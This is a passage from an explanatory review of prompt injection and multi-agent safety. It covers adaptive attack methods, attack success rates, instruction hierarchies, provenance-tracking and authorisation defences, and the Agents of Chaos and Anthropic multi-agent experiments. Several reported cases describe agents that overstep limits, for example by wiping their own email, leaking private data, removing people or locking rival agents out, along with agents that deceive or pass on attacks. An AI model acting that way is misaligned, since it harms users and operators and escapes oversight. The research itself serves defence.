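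In one such method, a language model writes several candidate attacks, and the tester runs the agent on each. A second language model scores how close the agent came to the attacker's goal. The method discards the weak candidates, writes variations on the strong ones and repeats the process, for up to 250 attempts per task. Another method evolves candidates over 31 generations of eight, or 248 attempts.

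A model with a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may have learned to resist only that set, rather than injection in general. Providers can train on published attacks and similar ones, which lowers the rate even if new attacks are no harder to write. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

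The agents that He and colleagues trained with their own method show a similar gap. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that ready-made attacks worked on these agents less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers who kept rewriting their attacks succeeded on up to 10% of tasks. Part of this gap may come from the choice of tasks, because these attackers worked on 40 tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model.

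Adaptive scores matter even when an attacker can't repeatedly query the victim's agent. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't do that or choose which agent reads it, but they can install the same open-source harness, pay for access to the same model and test attacks in private. The victim's agent then reads a single fixed text that is the product of hundreds of attempts. Testing on a different model can help too, since Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several model families.

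### Large collections of the same attack

To make agents more resistant, developers use automated tools to find attacks that work and then train the agent on them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a safer agent. They used two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections.

RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and collected 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each collection and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks, one fixed and two adaptive. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. For each trained model, the table shows how many of 40 tasks the most effective of the three attacks succeeded on. In supervised training, the model learns to copy recorded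 good behaviour, while in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for its own good behaviour.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection. This doesn't mean that training made agents easier to hijack than they would have been without it.

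The result is also weaker than the three-to-one count makes it look. For Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), and the results differ by only one or two tasks. The sizes differ substantially only for Qwen3-4B, where the larger collection did much worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. The collections also came from different tools, so something other than size may explain the differences. He and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that a larger collection can fail to give better protection, which the experiment does show.

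Their explanation is that a tool rewarded for each success tends to repeat a trick that works, such as persuading the agent that the user's task is already complete. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of automated attacks, notes that most earlier tools aimed for success and efficiency, but not explicitly for variety. RL-Hammer and PISmith encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by the model's word choices. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that their tool could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

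He and colleagues checked whether differently worded attacks relied on the same techniques. They had a language model describe how each attack worked, then grouped the descriptions into a dictionary of techniques. A language model also graded, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained attacks from a separate source. If a tool kept finding new techniques, this score should rise as its collection of attacks grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stalled or drifted down after an early stage. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for working attacks that the dictionary can't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models. The exact values deserve some caution because they depend on language models' descriptions and grades, but the difference is large.

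Resisting ten thousand attacks is by itself only weak evidence that an agent is secure, because those attacks might be variations on a few dozen ideas, and an attacker needs only one idea that the test did not include.

### Two hundred hostile pages

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an agent that reads all day may have many chances to fail. If each hostile page succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n pages succeeds is

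1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.005 and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at 139 pages and 99% at 919.

Real exposures are unlikely to be independent, and this can make a large difference. For Claude Opus 4.6 in screen control, the success rate on the first attempt was 17.8%, which by the formula makes a success within 200 attempts practically certain. The reported figure was 78.6%. Presumably attempts succeeded almost at once in some situations and failed all 200 times in others.

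Such differences lower the total. Suppose planted text never works on half of all agents and works 1% of the time on the other half. The average rate is 0.5%, but after 200 hostile pages only about 43% of agents will have failed, because the resistant half never fails and the vulnerable half's failure rate can't exceed 100%. In the extreme case, where all 200 pages carry the same text and it either always or never works on a given agent, reading it 200 times is no more dangerous than reading it once.

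Other kinds of dependence make matters worse. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will have a better chance on the hundredth than on the first, although in the contest successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Agents that share a model and a harness may share a weakness, so a text that works on one could work on thousands in the same week. The average number of successful attacks might be no higher than if the agents were independent, but an operator with a thousand identical agents would face those attacks all at once.

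A page can also affect how an agent with a memory reads later pages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks that build up across sessions. The contest tested a single turn. Claims about a risk that accumulates over months of reading are therefore largely extrapolations from much shorter tests.

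The formula also counts only hostile pages, and the experiments don't measure how often an agent meets one. The researchers planted an attack in all 169 cases in OpenClaw. If one page in 100 carried planted instructions, an agent would read about 20,000 pages before it had met 200 hostile ones, or about two million if the proportion were one in 10,000.

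## Training and software that rank inputs by their source

Most planted instructions would fail if the agent gave a stranger's text no authority over its actions. Providers try to train models to do this. Other developers leave the model unchanged and write software that records where each piece of text came from and limits what the agent may do with it. Both approaches require someone to rank the sources.

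### Written rules about whose instructions count

OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The highest level is "root" rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. The model's own earlier messages have no authority, and neither do tool outputs, quoted text, images and file attachments unless someone higher up delegates authority to them. A model may use the information in these inputs but should not obey instructions in them.

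OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". In the new version, OpenAI lists manipulation by third parties as one of three sources of risk and tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports another rule that preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

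Anthropic names three kinds of principal for its model Claude: Anthropic, operators and users. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should note the request and decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

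Another agent can be a principal, depending on its role. When one Claude model directs another, it acts as an operator or user, so a subagent should treat its orchestrator as its principal. The orchestrator should treat the subagent's output as information. Askell and colleagues add that an agent without the authority to approve something can only report that somebody else approved it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model needs explicit authorisation to create subagents. It must keep them within the scope of the sub-goals, costs and side effects that the user has agreed to, and pass on any request to stop.

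A subagent should therefore obey its orchestrator, but only within the limits of the orchestrator's own permission. It often cannot check those limits because it starts with a fresh context. If a web page has hijacked the orchestrator, the subagent receives the attacker's goal from its legitimate principal.

The rankings also depend on correct role labels, which the application sets. In 2025, OpenAI defined the user role as covering input from end users, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in marked blocks. A developer who forgets may give a web page the user's rank, much as OpenClaw gave the user's role to a stranger in a group chat.

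These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI says in both versions of the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### How a model learns the ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes the basic training method. It uses two kinds of example because a model has to learn when to follow lower-ranked instructions and when to ignore them.

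For cases without a conflict, the researchers split a compound request, such as one for a short poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For cases with a conflict, they added a lower-ranked instruction that the model should ignore and trained it to answer as though the instruction were absent. For example, if a user asks for a summary of a page that contains an instruction to recommend a product, the target answer is the summary the model would write without that instruction.

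In the notation used earlier, where δ is the added line, the training pushes the model towards

p(a | s, u, r ⊕ δ, o) = p(a | s, u, r, o)

for the lines that the trainers chose to add. This is close to the judgment integrity that Qu and colleagues define, except that training approximates it on examples and guarantees nothing about new ones. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and improved its robustness by up to 63% on their tests, including on some kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. The model also refused some harmless requests.

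They treated every instruction in a tool output as one to ignore. That rule is reasonable for a chatbot that browses the web, but it suits a coding agent less well because programmers often leave instructions in project files and expect the agent to follow them.

Newer training uses stronger attacks. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that the company can find and fix weaknesses before release. OpenAI also reports that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to reveal much. This is progress, but He and colleagues' work on repetitive attack collections suggests that a saturated test may prove less than it seems to.

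Injection scores, such as those NeuralTrust quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol, measure whether outside text can override the user, which is only one part of compliance. A model could score well and still let users override operators.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, object that training can't remove the underlying weakness, because the abilities that make a model good at following instructions also make it susceptible to planted ones. The low attack success rates of some 2026 models suggest that a model can get better at following instructions without becoming more susceptible. Training still gives no guarantee, as the usual reply accepts, but it makes successful attacks rarer, and software outside the model limits what the remaining ones can do.

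### An email task under provenance tracking

CaMeL, presented by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this second sort. It splits the work between two models and an ordinary program. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no third-party text. The other, called the quarantined model, reads third-party text but can't use tools. The program runs the plan and tracks where every value came from.

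Take an invented task. A user writes, "Priya emailed me her new address. Send her the March report." From this sentence alone, the planner writes a short program:

```
email   = find_latest_email(sender = "Priya")
address = extract(email, "Priya's new email address")
report  = get_file("March report")
send_email(to = address, attachment = report)
```

The program runs the first line and stores the message under the name `email`. The planner doesn't see it. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. The third line fetches the report. Each value now carries labels:

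| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | A message in the mailbox | No | The user and the sender |
| `address` | Extracted from `email` | No | The user and the sender |
| `report` | The user's own files | Yes | The user and the finance team |

When the program computes a new value from two old ones, x and y, the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted of them, and only people who may read both may read the result:

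trust(f(x, y)) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

readers(f(x, y)) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before running the last line, the program checks it against a policy. Suppose the policy lets the agent send a file only if the recipient already has permission to read it or the user supplied the address. Priya's new address meets neither condition, so the program pauses and shows the user the address and the message it came from. The user can approve the email or phone Priya first.

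If the message also contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to send the payroll file to an outsider, an ordinary agent might do it. Here the line can't add a step to the plan, because the planner finished the plan before the system opened the message, and the quarantined model that reads the line has no mail tool. The line can at most corrupt the value of `address`.

Without the policy, if the whole message were forged, the plan would still run as written and send the report to the forger. Wen and colleagues call this data-flow manipulation. In control-flow manipulation, planted text changes which tools the agent uses. A fixed plan protects against control-flow manipulation, but protection against false values depends on the policy. The labels are the same whether the message is genuine or forged. They help by showing the user that nobody has vouched for the address, but the user still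 has to find out whether it is Priya's.

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), uses similar labels without requiring a complete plan in advance. Its planner chooses one step at a time, so it can adapt to what it reads, and it can store tool outputs in variables without reading them. If it reads an untrusted variable, its context becomes untrusted too, and the policy can then block consequential tools.

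### What the restrictions cost

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated test environment, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some loss is unavoidable when the right next step depends on what a message contains. A user might write, "Read Priya's email and sort out whatever she needs." A planner without access to the email can't determine whether to book a room, correct a spreadsheet or send a file.

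Wen and colleagues argue that designs like this gain security by making plans rigid. In their design, AgentSys, the main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker. The worker reads the raw output in its own context and returns only the fields that the main agent requested, in a format that ordinary code checks. The main agent then decides what to do next, so it can adapt without reading the raw output.

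Another reason to keep raw text out of the main context is that an instruction in an early tool output stays there, and the model rereads it at every later step. In undefended tasks with four tool calls, attacks that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Rereading could plausibly explain the difference, but an early attack also leaves the agent more steps in which to carry it out, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rereading.

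With isolation alone, AgentSys cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%. Further checks on the workers' text and tool requests reduced it to 0.78%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate was 4.25%. When nobody was attacking it, the agent completed 64.36% of tasks with the defence and 63.54% without it. The difference is too small to show an improvement, but it does show that separating sources need not greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Whether AgentSys loses less than CaMeL for the same protection is still unclear, because the underlying models differed. CaMeL's designers also aim for a guarantee, while AgentSys relies partly on models to judge what is safe.

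In the email task, code can check that the worker returned a validly formatted email address, but a forger's address would also pass.

Other developers leave the agent's context as it is and check only its actions. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for incoming text to OpenClaw, followed by a check that allows each proposed tool call, blocks it or sends it to a human. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this stopped every attack that would otherwise have reached its goal. It interrupted about nine of 899 tool calls (1.00%) in ordinary work. But they built the defence for their own test cases and warn against treating the result as a general safety claim.

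Asking a human for approval lets an agent complete some tasks that a strict policy would block. But as OpenAI notes in the 2025 Model Spec, frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything. For example, a user who has approved forty harmless emails may not look closely at the address on the next one.

### Rerunning a step without the planted text

Provenance labels show which texts could have influenced an action. The March report depended on Priya's message because the program used a value from it. But in an ordinary agent, the model has read everything in its context, so labels alone would mark every action as possibly influenced by every page. To find out which text affected the action, someone has to change the text and run the model again.

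Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, turn this into a defence. After each tool returns its output, and before the agent acts, their software saves the agent's state. It then replays the next step with the same user request but with a cleaned version of the tool output, which keeps the facts relevant to the task and removes the instructions. If r* is the cleaned version, the quantity of interest is

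p(a | s, u, r, o) − p(a | s, u, r*, o)

In the earlier example, an agent asked only to summarise new mail is about to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. If it proposed this in nine of ten replays with the original mail and in none with the cleaned mail, the difference would be 0.9, and the planted line would almost entirely account for the action. If the user had asked the agent to forward the invoices, it would propose doing so with either version of the mail, and the difference would be near zero.

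Zhang and colleagues also replay the step with a probe in place of the user's request. If the agent still tries to send the invoices, this is further evidence that the mail is causing the action. They combine the scores from several consecutive tool outputs, because planted text can shift an agent gradually. The replays have no real effects. When the software finds that an action depends on planted instructions, it cleans the tool output and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

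For a single run, this comes close to testing the narrow claim. The user's request to read the mail also made a difference, so it doesn't identify a single cause. The answer depends on which alternative we compare with the actual run, and Zhang and colleagues choose the comparison that matters for security.

Redundant text is harder for these tests to handle. If two emails contain the same planted line, removing either one may change nothing, so each looks harmless on its own. An investigator could try removing every combination of emails, but 20 emails have more than a million combinations. Cleaning the whole mailbox at once avoids this problem but doesn't show which message was responsible.

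The test also relies on separating instructions from facts, which is already difficult for models. "The office has moved, so send the invoice to the new address" contains both. If the cleaner removes the sentence, the agent may send the invoice to the wrong place, but leaving it in may let a forger get the invoice.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with three models and three families of attack, and no attack succeeded. The agents completed an average of 76.10% of their tasks while under attack, 1.84 to 7.60 percentage points more than with the strongest competing defence, depending on the model. With that defence, between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks succeeded. In runs without an attack, AgentSentry raised false alarms 2.06% to 5.15% of the time.

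Attacks that never succeed in a test may still have a small true success rate. If 600 independent attempts all failed, the true rate could still be about 0.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), and the chance that at least one attack succeeds grows as an agent reads more hostile pages.

### Tying an action to a person's permission

An agent can act on the right text and still lack permission to act. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources on how to prevent this. They argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They report that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions.

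They propose a decision at each tool call that draws on two separate records. The delegation record shows who passed authority to whom, for example from a user through an operator and an orchestrator to a subagent. At each step the authority should stay the same or shrink:

scope(subagent) ⊆ scope(orchestrator) ⊆ scope(user's grant)

The provenance record identifies the source of the text that led to the proposed action. A tool call should go ahead only if the delegation record covers the action and the provenance record shows that the text came from a source allowed to use that authority.

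Suppose a hijacked orchestrator passes a subagent an attacker's instruction to send invoices by email. The subagent has a valid password for the mail account, and the instruction comes from its principal, so a system that checked only these things would let it send the invoices. But the user authorised only a summary of new mail, so sending invoices is out of scope, however many agents have relayed the order. Even if the user had also granted permission to send email, the provenance record would show that this order began in a stranger's message. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, in which an agent acts on a stranger's text with the user's authority. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem extended to a longer chain of agents.

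OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users of the company's always-on agents define what an agent may do on its own, and that a separate check runs before the agent acts. TechRepublic recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's permissions, and that a human approve all payments, data exports and destructive operations.

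Checking each call separately can miss their combined effect. An agent permitted to look up any single customer could copy the entire customer list, one lookup at a time. Surapani and colleagues identify two main unsolved problems: limiting the combined effect of calls and enforcing permissions while the agent runs.

A complete delegation record traces every action to the person who granted the authority for it, but someone else may have written the text that prompted the agent to use that authority. If a user grants an agent "full control of my inbox" and a stranger's email exploits this, an investigator needs the delegation record to trace the authority to the user and the provenance record to trace the text to the stranger.

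### Documents that are supposed to give instructions

All these designs work best when the user gives the instructions and third-party text only supplies information. But users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which users expect to follow the instructions in a project's README or AGENTS.md file. An assistant that labelled the file as third-party text and ignored its instructions would not be doing what the user wanted.

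OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lets users delegate authority to tool outputs, sometimes implicitly. Under the spec, the model should ignore instructions in a tool output that are unrelated to the task and follow low-risk instructions that the user clearly intended. It should ask the user about instructions that they may have intended but that could cause serious harm. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and clearly state what it assumed.

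Delegation can be partial. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the model to follow a customer's quoted preferences about style but not about substance. The preferences include ending each reply with a thank-you and granting any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should thank the customer but refuse the request for free shipping.

In a harder example, a user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The attacker's directions and the genuine ones would have the same provenance label, which would correctly show that they came from the company wiki. The delegation record would also correctly show that the user told the agent to follow the page. OpenAI wants the model to notice that the attacker's directions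 contradict normal security practice and to check with the user.

This works if the malicious direction looks strange, but a direction to download updates from a slightly different server might look normal. A record of every edit to the page would help the software distinguish the attacker's sentence from the IT department's, unless the attacker had stolen an IT employee's password.

Software can reduce the damage by restricting actions instead of sources. An administrator could decide that no document, however trustworthy, may authorise an agent to grant outsiders access. The agent would then refuse to follow the altered procedure without having to detect the attack. It would also refuse when the company did want to give an outside auditor access, so somebody would have to make an exception.

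Each of these rules contains a decision about whom to trust. OpenAI suggests that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and that a model should not trust a random web page at all. These are sensible defaults for programmers working on their employer's code. But if a programmer downloads and opens a stranger's project, the stranger wrote the AGENTS.md file in the current directory. The software can record that the file came from the stranger's repository, but the programmer, the employer or the maker of the coding tool has to decide whether the agent should obey it.

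## Experiments in which agents read each other's messages

An agent may also read text from another agent. An orchestrator and its subagents exchange tasks and results this way, and in other systems the workers also communicate with each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes agent teams in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel and coordinate with each other.

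These agents all work for one user, but agents with different operators can also meet, for example in a group chat, by email or on Moltbook, a social site for agents. Somebody else's agent is a third party, so the receiving model should treat its messages as information, but the model usually can't verify who operates the sender. In an OpenClaw group chat, another agent's message could presumably reach the model in the user role, as strangers' messages did in the wallet experiment.

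### One sentence through three agents

In an invented case, a café owner asks a team of agents to fix a card reader that keeps freezing. A researcher agent searches the web, a planner decides what to do, and a technician has access to the device. The researcher finds a forum post and passes one sentence from it to the planner, which passes it to the technician.

| Where the sentence appears | What it says |
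|---|---|
| Forum post | "I haven't tried it, but a friend says the firmware from CardFix stops the freezing." |
| Researcher's report to the planner | "Firmware from CardFix reportedly stops the freezing." |
| Planner's task for the technician | "Install the CardFix firmware to stop the freezing." |

The technician agent installs the firmware. Its context contains an instruction from its legitimate principal and no forum post, so even a model trained perfectly to recognize whose instructions to follow would follow that instruction.

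The first rewrite removed the mention of the friend and the admission that the author hadn't tried the firmware, and the second turned a report into an order. Both rewrites are understandable, since the planner needed a fix rather than the history of a rumour, and summaries are useful because they leave things out. But the technician would read the same words whether the forum author was honest or had planted the sentence.

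If the software carried provenance labels from agent to agent, they would mark the technician's task as derived from untrusted text. The researcher could also attach a link and a quotation to each claim, so that the planner could at least check it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a real pipeline, where agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the pipeline produced a confident estimate anyway.

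### Eleven cases with six agents

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven main cases in *Agents of Chaos*, their study of live OpenClaw agents. Four of the six agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a chat service. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another server. In the table, "outsider" means anyone without administrative control over the agent.

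| Case | What happened | Whose text set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A secret | Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret | An outsider's |
| 2. Obedience | Agents ran commands and disclosed emails for people who were not their operators | Outsiders' |
| 3. Private data | Jarvis sent out emails containing bank and medical details | An outsider's |
| 4. Loops | Two agents answered each other for at least nine days | An outsider's, then the agents' own |
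| 5. Storage | About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed the mail server | An outsider's |
| 6. Provider limits | Quinn's replies on politically sensitive topics broke off with an "unknown error" | An ordinary request, which the provider's service cut short |
| 7. Guilt | Ash agreed to leave its own server | An outsider's |
| 8. Impersonation | Ash deleted its files and handed over administrative access | An impostor's |
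| 9. Shared skills | Doug helped Mira learn to download research papers | A person's request, then the agents' own |
| 10. The constitution | Ash removed people from the server and tried to shut down other agents | An outsider's, in a document Ash had helped to write |
| 11. Libel | Ash emailed a false accusation to its contacts | An impostor's |

In most of these cases, a person persuaded an agent to do something. Only the loops, the shared skills and the constitution depended much on agents reading each other's messages.

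The agents carried out most requests that did not look harmful, even when the operator had nothing to gain. An outsider told one agent, Ash, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the person asking, and later the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, then disclosed the number when the outsider asked for the whole email.

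In the case of the secret, the outsider wanted Ash to delete one email, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. It looked for alternatives and raised the possibility of resetting the whole account. The outsider approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. After the reset, Ash lost access to its mail, but the email stayed on the provider's server. The outsider's request led to all of this, but the idea of the destructive reset first appeared in Ash's own text.

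In one case the operator was there to intervene, and the operator's words did settle the matter. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them rejected every remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash had spent more than an hour committing to leave when its operator told it that the server was Ash's own and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately replied that it would stay.

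### A constitution that an outsider could edit

An outsider persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for managing the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a public website, where the outsider could keep editing it. Anyone who inspected the memory file would have seen the link Ash had saved, but not any later changes to the document.

The outsider then added holidays. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to try to make other agents shut down. On another holiday, it could send professional emails on request without asking permission. When the outsider reminded Ash to check what day it was, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email meant to make Flux shut down. The outsider also added a table of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

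Ash also shared the link with other agents and explained what the document was for. Shapira and colleagues describe this as unprompted, meaning neither a person nor the constitution told Ash to share it, although they also mention other agents asking about the document. An agent that adopted the constitution would also be exposed to the outsider's later edits, even if the outsider had never contacted it. The study shows that the link spread, but not that a second agent obeyed the constitution.

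At least in Ash's case, the operator's prompt does little to explain the agent's behaviour. The outsider wrote the rules, Ash accepted them into its context, and the operator had allowed Ash to edit its memory.

### The infinite loop with a person in it

The looping case began when two agents seemed to be replying to each other without end, and their operator panicked and took Flux down. The researchers later found that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. Feenberg's advice to look at the prompt before calling an agent autonomous was right in this case.

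They then tried to produce a real loop. In the first attempt, an outsider told Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed, and it stopped sensibly after about three minutes. In the second, Ash set up two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the job was done.

The third attempt went wrong in a way that a single agent's chat with a user would not. Flux was supposed to compare notes with Ash, but it mistook its own earlier Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the mistake but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes. Each Discord message carried a user ID, which is something like an author field, but Flux drew the wrong conclusion from it.

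In the fourth attempt, an outsider told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

This exchange is easy to overinterpret. The outsider had asked for an exchange with no end and had opened it with a question about coordination, so the agents were mostly following instructions, though not their operator's. The volume was also low: 60,000 tokens in nine days is about 6,700 a day, roughly a third of what the simulated bug fix with Claude Code used in one session. But the agents were almost always replying to each other, and the outsider did not need to write anything more to keep the exchange going.

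### Attacks the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases that did not go as planned. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement containing disguised instructions for every agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions and refused. It also refused when the instructions came in an image and dismissed more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags. Other agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly.

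Reading each other's messages sometimes made agents more careful. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their operator reminded them to check their email, the two posted summaries of their recent activity, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same pattern on both of them. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests. In another case, both rejected an email that claimed an impostor had taken over their operator's accounts. They were right to reject it, but they checked the claim by sending a question to the Discord account that the email said was compromised, and then each treated the other's agreement as further support.

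The researchers set out to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough, so their results don't give a failure rate. Several of them tried to impersonate an operator before one succeeded, and they did not document every failed attempt. The two models ran on separate servers and faced different tests, so the cases can't show which was safer. The experiments also had no control. To learn whether agents trust other agents more than they trust people, someone would have to send the same message from an agent and from a person and compare the replies.

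### Instructions that spread

A planted instruction can include a request to pass it on. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, traces research on such self-perpetuating injections back to Lee and Tiwari in 2024. How far one spreads depends on two quantities familiar from epidemics. If an agent's messages reach k other agents, and each of them follows the instruction and passes it on with probability p, then the average number of new cases per agent is

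R = k × p

The instruction tends to die out when R is below 1. With p at 0.5%, an agent that writes to 50 others produces 0.25 new cases on average, while one that writes to a database read by 1,000 agents produces 5. Per-message resistance that is adequate in a small group may therefore be too low in a large one.

Real spread would be less regular. Summarising can lose a planted instruction, as it lost the forum author in the card reader example, so only text that survives rewriting gets far. Agents that share a model may also all resist a text or all follow it, because they can behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name.

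Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Anderson suspects this is partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied influence that passes through subtle associations in text. A filter would have more trouble catching this influence because there may be no visible instruction to remove.

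Behaviour can also spread by example. In a security test at OpenAI in 2026, agents found a way to leave each other messages, and one reasoned that it should continue an attack because its peers were doing so. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the peers may have encouraged agents that were already inclined to do so. OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents, which would mean that the models' weights partly explain the behaviour.

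### Harmless instructions that conflict

Anthropic ran a controlled comparison, which the Discord study lacked. Researchers told three copies of a model to convert the same server software, each to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

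Each of the three instructions was an ordinary request that would pass any inspection on its own. Someone who read all three together would have seen the conflict immediately, so checking the prompts could have prevented the trouble, but only if the same person checked them all. That rarely happens when agents have different operators.

The result also depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the conversions they had been told to make. The agents' agreement had replaced the user's instructions, though most people would probably prefer that to a fight.

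Other experiments measured how much agents rely on what other agents tell them. In one, an agent made decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies were detectable, but nobody told the agent to look for them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because their members left facts unsaid or disregarded them.

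In these two tests, distrusting the agent that disagrees with the others helps against a lying scout but hurts when that agent holds the decisive fact. An operator therefore can't fix both problems with one line in the prompt about trusting or doubting other agents.

### Sorting the failures

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built the most widely used classification of how teams of agents fail, called MAST. As *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) explains, they developed it from 150 records of runs with the help of expert annotators, whose agreement was high (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then applied it more widely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the totals as 1,642 records from seven frameworks, with labels from a language model, and 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

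- faults in the design of the system, such as poor task or role specifications
- misalignment between agents, such as a breakdown in communication
- failures to verify the result

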